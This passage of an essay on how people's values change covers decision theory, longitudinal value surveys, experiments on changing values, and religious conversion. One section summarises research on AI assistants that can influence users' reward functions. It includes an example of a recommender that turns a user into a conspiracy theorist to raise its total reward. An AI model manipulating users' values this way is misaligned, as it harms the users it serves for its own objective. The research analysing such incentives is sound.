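Giving weight to future selves also brings back some of the hedonistic agent's problem. Suppose a drug would make the woman love counting blades of grass so much that she would value that life at 100. Her present self values it at 0. The average still favours the drug unless she gives the later self a weight of less than 0.06. Pettigrew partly avoids this by giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present ones. That seems sensible, but it reduces the later self's influence most when the change is largest.

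Some decision theorists think that only present preferences should count. They can point out that most people already care about what they will want later, so giving the later self a separate weight may count the same concern twice. This argument is weaker for someone who disapproves of the person they expect to become. A man who despises money but expects to love it at fifty might deliberately save nothing. On the present-preference view he may be rational, while Pettigrew would ask him to give his older self's preferences at least some weight.

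### Helping someone whose values can change

An AI assistant can face the same problem on behalf of its user, but it may also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a user whose *reward function*, which scores each step, depends on his state of mind. The assistant's actions can change that state.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure 100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will show him conspiracy theories, because over three steps this earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than it would get by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar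 objective.

Using only the user's initial reward function doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the system will keep him one and bring him back if he begins to lose interest. Another user, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every step −10.

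Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| How the assistant scores each step | Weakness |
|---|---|
| By the user's reward function at that step | Rewards changing the user into someone easier to please |
| By his final reward function | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| By his initial reward function | Can lock in early values or lead to a life he hates |
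| By the reward functions he would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping his values improve beyond their natural course |
| By his reward function at that step, with no influence allowed | May leave almost nothing the assistant can do |
| By his reward function at that step, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the assistant less useful |
| By one reward function chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
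| By all his possible reward functions, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring by the user's initial reward function is similar to the realistic agent's reasoning, and scoring by his reward function at each step is similar to the hedonistic agent's. Omohundro's argument gives an agent acting on its own behalf a reason to use its present function. An assistant has less reason to use the user's present function, because its job is to help the user, who may have good reasons to change his mind.

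Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics alone may not determine the right objective. For example, a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones can be modelled with the same reward functions as Bob. Many people would want the assistant to encourage the boy but would not want it to influence Bob in the same way.

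## Surveys that follow the same people for years

Researchers can't observe people's weights and component value functions, but they can ask the same people every few years what matters to them. Most who do this use Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, each of which is a broad goal.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement) |
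| Between the two groups | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) |

The values form a circle in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values tend to favour the same action, and values on opposite sides tend to favour different ones. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an employee whose boss asks for something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction. A person can value both freedom and obedience, because they aren't opposites in meaning, but she will often have to choose between them.

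### What the questionnaires can record

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 items, such as "equality", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). In a simpler questionnaire, they read descriptions of people who care about various things and answer "How much like you is this person?" Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of their ratings, because some people rate everything highly and because most choices set one value against another.

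This scoring builds in a trade-off between values. Suppose a woman rates ten values with one question each, and her rating of achievement rises by 1 while the others stay the same. Her average rises by 0.1, so her achievement score rises by 0.9 and each of her other scores falls by 0.1, although she may care about those values as much as before. If all ten ratings rise by 1, her scores don't change.

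It makes sense to look at relative importance, because only the ratios between weights affect choices, but subtracting a person's average rating doesn't preserve those ratios. If someone had only two values and her weights on them doubled from 6 and 4 to 12 and 8, her choices would stay the same but her scores would change from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2. The ratings are also only loosely comparable to weights, because nobody tells respondents how wide a range of outcomes each value covers.

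Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in a value's importance, shown by how people rate or rank it on a questionnaire. By this definition, every change these surveys detect looks like a reweighting. A woman who has reevaluated success may still give achievement the same rating, and her scores may also stay the same if she adopts a value that isn't on the list.

The survey could show her adopting a listed value, since a rating can rise from 0 to 4. But researchers average the ratings of up to eight items for each value and subtract her overall average, so a rise from 0 to 4 looks the same as a rise from 3 to 7. A rating of −1 could record a negative weight, but people seldom use it. In one of Bardi and colleagues' student samples, 71 per cent never did. Researchers also don't ask whether people want something for its own sake, so a higher rating for security could mean that someone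 now needs it for another purpose.

### Whether opposite values move in opposite directions

Bardi and colleagues (2009) measured people's values twice in each of four samples. The last column of the table gives the *rank-order stability*, which is the correlation between people's scores on a value at the two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else and about 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second.

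| Sample | Interval | Rank-order stability, least to most stable value |
|---|---|---|
| 811 school students, mostly in Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| 129 British university students | 1 year | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| 135 Australian adults, aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |

For each person, the researchers subtracted the first score on every value from the second. They then made maps that placed two values close together if people's scores on them tended to rise and fall together. On all four maps, the values appeared in roughly the order of Schwartz's circle, with a few misplacements. For example, when someone's score for conformity rose, security and tradition tended to rise slightly and self-direction to fall. The researchers suggest that a person who came to care more about both conformity and self-direction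 would keep facing conflicts between them, and would eventually resolve this by caring less about one.

If people changed one weight at a time, the ratios between their other weights would stay the same. The maps suggest instead that related weights change together, so two numbers, one for each axis of the circle, might be enough to describe a change of values. But the two dimensions of each map accounted for only 33 to 36 per cent of the variation in people's changes. Because the ten scores must sum to zero, they can change in only nine independent directions. Two of these would account for 22 per cent of the variation even if the changes had no pattern, and for rather more in samples of about 120 people. Most of the variation must therefore be noise or changes that don't follow the circle.

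The scoring is another reason for caution, because when changes have to balance to zero, a rise in one value forces a fall elsewhere. Bardi and colleagues (2009) correctly reply that nothing forces the fall onto the *opposite* values. They also repeated the analysis with each person's ranking of the values, which is the same with or without the subtraction. But in a ranking, too, one value can move up only if another moves down. The Australian questionnaire has the same effect because it asked people to pick the most and least important values from a set. The study is good evidence about which values fall relative to others, but it doesn't show that someone who comes to care more about tradition must care less about freedom in absolute terms.

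Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, tested whether conflict between values causes change. They followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples and found that those whose values fitted the usual pattern badly at the start were more likely to change their values later. One would expect this if people resolve conflicts between their values, but also if some participants answered carelessly, because careless answers would fit the pattern badly and would differ the next time.

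### Twelve years of Dutch adults

According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies that track adults' values cover between three months and three years, and only two earlier projects had followed adults long enough to study development over the lifespan. One of them, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), used seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. It matched 27 of the 36 items in an older questionnaire to nine of Schwartz's ten values (all but tradition).

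Over the twelve years, rank-order stability averaged 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was above the median on a value in 2008 had about a 65 per cent chance of being above it in 2020, compared with 50 per cent if the two scores were unrelated. Self-direction was the most stable value, at 0.48, and power the least, at 0.38.

Leijen and colleagues also correlated each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 with the same person's ordering in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and the lowest score was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. Such a reversal could reflect a real change in values or random answers. The average probably overstates how stable people's values are, because nearly everyone puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers would have fairly similar orderings.

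*Mean change*, the change in a group's average score, is separate from rank-order stability. If everyone's score for security rose by the same amount, rank-order stability would be perfect even though everyone had changed. The mean would stay the same if half the group's scores rose and the other half's fell by the same amount. The table gives both measures for each generation. The last two columns show twelve times the yearly trend in Leijen and colleagues' model for a woman without higher education.

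| Generation (number of people) | Average age in 2008 | Rank-order stability | Change in stimulation | Change in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1925–45 (285) | 68 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Born 1946–64 (865) | 54 | 0.47 | −0.17 | +0.18 |
| Born 1965–79 (343) | 37 | 0.43 | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Born 1980–92 (106) | 21 | 0.34 | −0.55 | +0.36 |

The youngest group changed most. The value they placed on stimulation fell by an average of about 0.7 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. This is a large shift, but an average doesn't show how any one person changed. The model also estimates how much individual trends vary. If those trends follow a bell curve, about one in eight of the youngest group came to value stimulation more, as did more than one in three of the generation born between 1946 and 1964.

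In 2008 the youngest generation valued hedonism much more than the oldest, but none of the generations changed in hedonism over the twelve years. The difference seems to come from when people were born, as Inglehart's theory predicts. Comparing generations at a single time can therefore mislead, in this case by suggesting that people lose interest in pleasure as they age. Inglehart's theory does less well with stimulation, which fell among people who were already in their forties and fifties.

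The sample may overstate stability because it includes only people who answered all seven surveys. They were 24 per cent of those who answered in 2008, and were older and slightly better educated than the rest. People whose lives had changed drastically may have been more likely to drop out. The stimulation score also depends on a single item, "an exciting life", and the youngest group had only 106 members.

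### German panels and other studies

The other long project, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), used two German surveys. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 in 1999 to 46 in 2017. Rank-order stability between consecutive waves, about three and a half years apart, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. On a scale from 0 to 8, average scores rose from 4.67 to 5.16 for conservation and from 6.19 to 6.41 for self-transcendence, while self-enhancement fell by about 0.2. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 in the first ten years and then returned to 4.76, so a comparison of only the first and last waves would have missed the change.

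The second survey covered 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. Conservation and self-transcendence again rose with age and self-enhancement fell, but openness to change declined overall. The survey used questions that weren't written for Schwartz's theory, such as how important it is to have children, which counted towards conservation. Someone could score higher on that question because she had met a partner she wanted children with.

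Smallenbroek and colleagues reject the view that values are stable in adulthood. They point out that more than 40 per cent of the variation in the activists' scores came from differences between the same person's answers at different times. But steady individual trends explained only 3 to 5.5 per cent of the variation. The rest of the variation within people was either fluctuation or measurement error.

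The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, which covers 19 publications on 25 adult samples, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It reports moderate to high rank-order stability and small changes that rarely match either theoretical predictions or the differences between age groups.

If the ratings reflect something like weights, a change in them should be followed by changes in people's views on particular questions. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) provides some evidence of this. Values influenced later attitudes more than attitudes influenced later values, especially for attitudes to marriage and income equality. The effects were small, and the links with attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia were the weakest.

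### Lasting changes and temporary ones

Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition at 4 in one survey and 6 in the next. If he has lastingly updated his view, the best guess for the third survey is 6. If he has a settled level and his answers vary around it, both ratings are equally good evidence of that level, and the best guess is 5. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) used this difference to compare the two explanations in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey asked the same Americans three times. The results were complex, but fitted settled dispositions better than lasting updates. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behaviour and prominent issues.

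Most of those questions weren't about terminal values, but the Dutch figures support the same conclusion. Leijen and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.53 between one survey and the next, and it was nearly the same whether the surveys were one year apart or three. If each change lasted and each answer depended only on the one before, the correlation between the first and last surveys would be the product of the six correlations between successive surveys, about 0.02, but it was 0.44. Most of the change from one survey to the next must therefore have been noise or temporary variation.

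Underneath it there may still be slow drift. Suppose a survey measures a person's settled level with some error, and the level itself drifts at a steady rate. The correlation between surveys that are k intervals apart is then

$$r_k = R\,s^k$$

where R is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in settled levels, and s is the correlation between people's settled levels from one survey to the next. (This treats the intervals as equal, which they weren't.) Correlations of 0.53 over one interval and 0.44 over six imply that R is about 0.55 and s about 0.96. Over twelve years, settled levels would then correlate at about 0.80. On that estimate, a person above the median in 2008 had roughly an 80 per cent chance of still being there in 2020, instead of 65 per cent. It is a rough calculation, but it suggests that someone's underlying priorities change a good deal less than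 her answers do.

Surveys with only two waves can't separate the two kinds of change. Bardi and colleagues (2009) accept that the changes in their samples may have been fleeting. They cite a study of Finnish adolescents and students, in which security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. That study compared different groups of students rather than following the same ones. Bardi and Goodwin would count the temporary rise as a real change in values, but it fits the definition of value drift only if the students' terminal values changed for a while. The students may just have been thinking about terrorism more than usual.

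### Migration, parenthood and work

Bardi and colleagues (2009) asked their Australian adults which of 33 events, from the death of a spouse to a change of school, had happened to them in the previous two years. People who had been through more disruptive events showed more change in their values overall, with a correlation of 0.25. Differences in life events therefore accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in how much people's values changed, and age accounted for less.

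The events didn't push people's values in any consistent direction. Tradition was the only individual value whose amount of change they predicted, and they didn't predict whether it would rise or fall. The researchers suggest that a shock makes some people more devout and leads others to give up their faith. The commitment model similarly separates the intensity of an experience from the preferences it suggests. A list of events scored for how disruptive they are measures something like intensity, but not those preferences.

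Studies of one kind of life transition can look for changes in particular values. But police officers may value conformity because the job has changed them (socialisation) or because people who value conformity join the police (self-selection). In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) followed new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. They first measured each group's values shortly after the transition began and compared them with those of a relevant comparison group. In all three studies, people's values already fitted their new situation at that point. Signs of socialisation were clearer when more aspects of life had changed, so they were clearest among the migrants.

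The proposed explanation is that people can pursue a value in another part of their lives. A police officer who values independence can pursue it in his hobbies, so his job puts little pressure on him to give it up. A migrant changes country, language, work and friends all at once, which leaves fewer places to pursue values that no longer fit. This seems plausible, but the migrants also chose to move. Some may have left because their priorities were already shifting, in which case the change in values helped to cause the move. The first survey also came after the transition had begun, so it may have missed some early socialisation.

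*Ingrian-Finnish Remigrants 2008-2013* avoids the last problem. It surveyed Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland, first while they were still in Russia and then three more times. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) found that security became more important to such migrants after the move. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues note that this was attributed to the migrants' feeling less secure rather than to socialisation, since Finns don't rate security especially highly. In 2013 Lönnqvist's group published a follow-up on a "rebound effect" in personal values, which suggests that at least part of the change was temporary.

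The migrants' utility functions may not have changed. Suppose the component value function for security is the square root of how secure a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For someone at 0.64, a gain of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the score. If moving abroad reduces her security to 0.16, the same gain adds 0.11. Extra security is now worth nearly twice as much to her, so she might well tell a researcher that security has become more important, even though the function and its weight are the same. When she feels safe again, her answer should return to its old level, whereas a lasting increase in the weight should keep it higher. The same reasoning could explain why the importance people gave to security rose and then fell after 11 September.

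Parenthood raises a similar question. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values. A mother may have come to care more about order and safety for their own sake, or she may want them because they are good for the baby. In the second case, the change would derive from a new terminal value, her concern for this particular child. None of the ten values refers to that concern. It might raise her benevolence score, but only a little, because most people already rate benevolence very highly.

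The surveys offer limited evidence about Paul's claim that having a child can transform a person's core preferences. According to *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, rank-order stability remains moderate to high even through potentially life-changing transitions, so such events don't usually change people's broad priorities much. But a parent might have much the same ten scores as before and now be willing to die for their child.

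### Leaving a movement

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, have also collected data on how many people leave their community. They often use "value drift" to mean becoming less of an effective altruist. One definition counts people as dropouts if they stop both taking part in the community and working in ways it considers high-impact.

Such figures help people plan a charity or a career, because they show how often people continue with work they meant to do for decades. They are much weaker evidence about terminal values. A member may stop donating because she took a pay cut to work for a charity, always planned to give more when she was young, fell out with other members, burned out, or decided that a different cause does more good. In all these cases she could care about other people as much as she ever did. The figures can also miss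 real drift, because someone whose friends and salary depend on the movement might stay for years after losing interest in its aims.

Even a real loss of enthusiasm may not be a lasting change. People are most likely to join a movement when their enthusiasm for it is unusually high. If each person's enthusiasm varies around a stable level, many will later be less enthusiastic than when they joined, even though that level hasn't changed. To distinguish this from drift, researchers would need to know how much members cared about helping others before they joined.

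The counts also include people who become less altruistic but not those who become more so, and joining the movement can be as large a change in values as leaving it. Researchers could learn more by asking members and former members the same questions every year about specific trade-offs, such as how much salary they would give up to save one more life through a charity they trust. If a member left but her answer stayed the same, she would have changed her plans but not the weight she gives to other people's lives. If the amount she would give up had been falling for years before she left, that would be much better evidence of drift than her leaving.

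## Experiments that try to change people's values

Surveys rarely show why someone's values changed, because people choose their own jobs and countries. Experimenters can instead assign people at random to a treatment meant to change a particular value. If the treated group then differs from the control group by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

### Freedom and equality

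The psychologist Milton Rokeach began a series of such experiments at Michigan State University in 1966. He thought that a few dozen values determine a person's thousands of attitudes. People often hold inconsistent values without noticing, and he expected anyone made aware of this to become dissatisfied with themselves and change. He called desirable end states, such as freedom, "terminal" values, and desirable ways of behaving, such as honesty, "instrumental" values. His terms don't match the definitions used here, because someone can value honesty for its own sake, or want equality only because it keeps the peace.

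In the best-known experiment, students ranked 18 values and then saw that other students at the university had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that those other students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and showed that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher. Students could then compare these rankings with their own. A control group ranked the values but got no feedback.

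The treated students later ranked both values higher than before, especially equality. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports that Rokeach's procedure has produced changes lasting more than six months. Months after the experiment, the students received a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and more of the treated students responded than the untreated ones. A student might rank equality highly to please a psychologist, but is less likely to join an organisation for that reason, especially if they don't connect the letter to the experiment.

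The wording of the message seems to have mattered. In a 1972 thesis, Brown replaced "freedom" with "happiness" in the argument, and students still came to value equality more over six weeks. When he replaced "civil rights" as well, the treatment had no significant effect on anything he measured. Brown concluded that mentioning civil rights made students feel selfish, and that this produced the change. If so, Rokeach had not found a method that would work equally well for any value.

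Brown's first group also did not become more favourable to civil rights. This is odd if equality had gained weight, because the things that best serve equality should then have gained the most support. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen set out to study the link between an induced change in a value and attitudes to things that serve it. Perhaps the attitudes of Brown's students needed more time to change. But the message had also linked the word "equality" to civil rights, so a student who already supported civil rights may have moved equality up the list because she now saw it as the name for something she cared about. Her ranking would then have changed without any change in her utility function.

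Other researchers used the method on outcomes that are harder to fake. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, found that successful dieters, unlike unsuccessful ones, valued wisdom more than happiness. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to hear about this difference, join a group discussion or get no treatment. The people who heard about it lost more weight. This is good evidence that the procedure affects behaviour. But the participants already wanted to lose weight, so hearing that successful dieters value wisdom gave them an instrumental reason to value it too.

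### A television programme as an experiment

Rokeach and his colleagues later tried the method on whole towns. On 27 February 1979, the local CBS, NBC and ABC stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State all broadcast *The Great American Values Test*, which left viewers with few alternatives. The actor Ed Asner and the news presenter Sandy Hill hosted the half-hour programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experiment leaves no doubt about television's power to influence moral values* describes the viewers as unwitting subjects.

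Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube reported the results in a 1984 book named after the programme. They compared the Tri-Cities with Yakima, a nearby city where the programme did not air. They later sent residents appeals for money from organisations whose work served the values it had promoted. People who had watched without interruption gave more than people who hadn't watched.

The donations make it unlikely that viewers were only giving agreeable answers in a survey. But the design is weaker than that of the student experiments because people chose whether to watch, and those who watched half an hour on values may have been more generous to begin with. The comparison between cities avoids that problem, but with only one city in each group, any other difference between them could have affected the results.

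### How changing one value affects others

Rokeach's experiments mainly measured changes in the values they promoted. Maio and colleagues tested whether changing some values also changes others, as Schwartz's circle predicts. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, four from each of the circle's main groups. Students in each of four experimental conditions then saw an invented "average ranking" by Cardiff students that put the four values from one group at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read a favourable description of people with these priorities, and explained in writing why their fellow students might have them. Control students did a memory task.

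Everyone then ranked 16 different values, again four from each group. For example, a student who had read that her peers ranked loyalty, equality, helpfulness and world peace highest might now rank honesty, forgiveness and social justice. The table shows how many places each group of values moved on average. Positive numbers mean the values rose in importance.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
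|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

Most of the drop in the other values was in the opposite group, and the other two groups never differed significantly from the control condition. If the ranking had forced all the other values down equally, each of the three groups would have fallen by about 0.8 places. The students weren't copying this pattern from the invented ranking, which put opposite values at about the same level as unrelated ones. If the rankings reflect weights, this is a reweighting in which several weights change together. The experiment is better evidence for such a pattern than the survey correlations, because the experimenters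 chose which values to promote.

Only nine students suspected that the study was about changing values, and Maio and colleagues excluded them. Most of the others were puzzled by the idea, since they had ranked different values the second time. Few can therefore have been trying to please the experimenter, but they may still have wanted to resemble their fellow students. They may also have taken the ranking as evidence of what is worth caring about. Either way, learning that the ranking was invented should have moved them back towards their original priorities. Maio and colleagues couldn't test this, because they explained the study after the second ranking and didn't ask for a third.

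### Persuading oneself to be kind

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) describes a 30-minute intervention that promotes benevolence without using invented feedback. Students read evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, go through a checklist of common helpful acts, describe a time when they were helpful, and write an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. Control students do similar exercises on the flexibility of personality.

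The design combines two routes to change from Bardi and Goodwin's model in *Dual Route to value change*. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind without much thought, as the checklist might. On the effortful route, the person thinks about the value and decides how much it matters, as the essay requires. The automatic route needs repeated cues to produce a lasting change.

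Arieli and colleagues ran three experiments with 142 students in total. Ratings of benevolence rose in the United States and in Israel, and the Israeli students also became more willing to volunteer. In the last experiment, the increase was still there four weeks later. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, give the effect on ratings as 0.53 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.43 four weeks after the last. The second figure is imprecise because only 29 students had the treatment in the last experiment.

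With so many exercises in one session, it is hard to know which worked. The essay also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a student who has just argued that benevolence matters might feel inconsistent giving it a low rating.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles, all based on Schwartz's theory. Most participants were university students, and most experiments tried to increase concern for others. The experiments generally found significant effects. Where the articles reported effect sizes, the average was small to medium. The reviewers warn that researchers often don't publish failed experiments, so the true average is probably smaller.

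Only two of the experiments, one by Arieli and colleagues and one by the Japanese researcher Hirose, measured values again weeks or months later. Hirose asked people to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of a list of values. Ratings rose immediately, but after three months only the increases for protecting the environment, social justice and social order remained. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced the last two. Chance could also explain the result, since a few increases may appear to last when researchers test many values.

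The largest effects came from a simulated space mission in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days. They came to value benevolence more, and power and universalism less. The reviewers infer that adapting to a new situation is the most effective way to change values. That may be right, but this study is poor evidence for it because it had only four volunteers and no control group.

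Russo and colleagues recommend repeated interventions in everyday settings. *A web-based prosocial intervention can shape adolescents' values* (Russo et al.) reports some success with one such intervention, tried with pupils in online schooling during the COVID-19 pandemic. But *Exploration of children's value patterns in relation to environmental education programmes* (2023) found no significant change in how much 63 New Zealand participants valued nature, up to three months after a programme. They had valued it highly from the start, so there was little room for an increase.

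### Arguments that protect a value

Some of the reviewed experiments are relevant to the commitment model, in which two people can hold a value equally strongly but differ in how easily they give it up. These experiments are based on the idea that many values are truisms, so widely accepted that people have never needed reasons for them, which should make them easy to attack. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had students write arguments for or against equality and then read an essay attacking it. Afterwards, these students rated equality about 0.57 standard deviations higher than the control group did. Even arguing against equality helped students defend it, perhaps because it prepared them for the attack.

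This supports the suggestion that arguments can strengthen commitment, although writing them may simply have increased the weight of equality before the students saw the essay. Blankenship and Wegener (2012) separated commitment from weight better by asking people to recall a time when they felt either confident or doubtful about the value of freedom. The task changed how sure people were of their view of freedom, but not how favourable that view was.

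### What a higher rating could mean

Random assignment shows that these treatments caused the changes in people's ratings, but a rating can rise for several reasons. Suppose a student gives helping others a weight of 0.4 and free time a weight of 0.6. Volunteering for an afternoon scores 0.8 on helping and 0.3 on free time, while staying at home scores 0.2 on helping and 0.9 on free time. The weighted totals are 0.50 for volunteering and 0.62 for staying at home, so she stays at home. After a treatment, she rates helping as more important.

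If her weights have really changed to 0.55 and 0.45, volunteering is worth 0.575 and staying at home about 0.515, so she volunteers. If the treatment has only made helping salient, the extra attention might produce the same weights today, but they will return to 0.4 and 0.6 as that attention fades. If she only wants to please the experimenter, her weights haven't changed. But she now knows what he hopes to hear, and his approval might add 0.15 to the value of saying yes. Volunteering for him would then be worth 0.65, and she would agree.

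| Explanation | Rating of helping | Experimenter asks her to volunteer | A stranger asks the same day | A stranger asks a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change in weight | Rises | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Temporary salience | Rises | Agrees | Agrees | Refuses |
| Wish to please | Rises | Agrees | Refuses | Refuses |

Most of the experiments cover only the first column or two, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Salience is a serious alternative explanation because very slight treatments also change ratings. In one reviewed experiment, ten pictures associated with Western or Chinese culture shifted bicultural participants' value ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly as much as the benevolence intervention did. The pictures probably didn't change what participants care about for its own sake.

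Salience can affect behaviour too. In another experiment by Maio and colleagues, students who had just sorted words related to benevolence offered more time for unpaid research than a control group, and those who had sorted words related to achievement offered less. Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues (2015), in *Subliminal Influence on Generosity*, flashed words connected with prosocial values for 17 milliseconds before people decided how much to give to charity. Donations rose by 10 to 17 per cent among people with strong prosocial preferences. This would make sense if attention multiplies a weight, since doubling a weight near zero has little effect. But some participants could recognise some of the words, and the results were weaker when the researchers took this into account. Many well-known priming effects have also failed to replicate in other laboratories.

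Rokeach's follow-up comes closest to the last column, because the letter arrived months later and from another organisation. But a letter about civil rights might have reminded the treated students of a psychologist implying that they were selfish, which would have made equality salient again only for them. To test this, researchers could remind both groups of the same values just before measuring their choices. If the treated group still chose differently, temporary salience would be a less likely explanation.

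A lasting change in weight would also not necessarily be a change in a terminal value. Students in the benevolence intervention read about the benefits of focusing on others. A student who learned that helping people would make her happier might rate benevolence higher for the sake of her own happiness, which would be a derived change.

Rokeach's theory raises a similar question, because in it students change their values to stop feeling dissatisfied with themselves. That feeling might only be the cause of the change, as the letter was for the bereaved man who lost his taste for company. Or the students might want equality as a means to self-respect. An experimenter could test this by giving some of the treated students another reason to think well of themselves, such as praise for their honesty. If equality then fell back down their rankings, they had probably wanted it as a means to self-respect.

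## Reports of conversion and other wholesale changes

The experiments mostly produced small or medium changes in how people rated a few values. Some people report far larger changes, in which they stopped caring within hours about much of what had mattered to them and began to care about something else. If any changes are too drastic to describe as new weights on old values, these should be among them.

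### Converting and drifting

Religious conversion is the best-known kind of wholesale change, but the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit points out in *Big Decisions* (2006) that people also convert away from religion, and into and out of communism. Her earlier essay *Opting* sets out her main distinctions. She thinks standard decision theory works for ordinary decisions but not for those that change the beliefs and utilities a person will later use to judge the decision. When someone knowingly makes such a decision between two lives and can't go back, she calls it *opting*. The early Zionist settlers who left everything behind for Palestine may be an example.

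A person who is *converting* also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels she has no choice. Afterwards she typically sees her old life as wrong or even wicked. A person who is *drifting* makes a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. People can drift into a career, a marriage or a life of crime, and they can see which steps mattered only in retrospect.

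These definitions depend on how the change seems to the person, so an observer may not be able to tell an opter from a convert. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy, who went to live as a peasant among peasants, was a convert. But many people who formally change their religion don't convert in her sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler left Judaism for Christianity to remove an obstacle to their careers. A change like that can leave every terminal value unchanged, so the number of people who switch religion is a poor guide to how often people's values change.

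A convert's view of his old life might show what has happened to his utility function, though the feeling of having no choice doesn't. Suppose a trader used to prefer being feared to being ignored, other things equal, and prefers being ignored after his conversion. Changing the weight on status can't reverse that preference if the weight stays positive. Either he now judges status by a different standard, or some other value has begun to count against being feared.

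Gradual drift can change a person's values as much as a conversion does. If the weight a lawyer gives to money rises by 0.02 a year, she won't notice the change in any one year, but in 25 years it will go from 0.2 to 0.7. A researcher who met her only at the beginning and the end might think she had undergone a conversion. A researcher could also miss the long history behind a sudden change of preference, since on the threshold model a commitment can weaken for years before the preference changes.

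### Can a convert's old values explain the new ones?

Ullmann-Margalit argues that the usual rules for revising beliefs and desires can't describe these big changes. With Jeffrey's rule, one can calculate how a change in a few beliefs affects the others. But in a big decision, she thinks, too many probabilities and desirabilities are liable to change at once for the rule to work. The person also divides up the world differently and pays attention to different evidence. She compares this to a gestalt switch, in which the background of a picture becomes the figure.

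Generalised conditioning would fail here, because it needs a fixed partition and stable conditional desirabilities. The weighted sum might fail too. If the convert no longer thinks in terms of "career" and "family", there may be no fact about how much weight she now gives each. But Ullmann-Margalit describes a possibility and doesn't claim to have measured how often it occurs.

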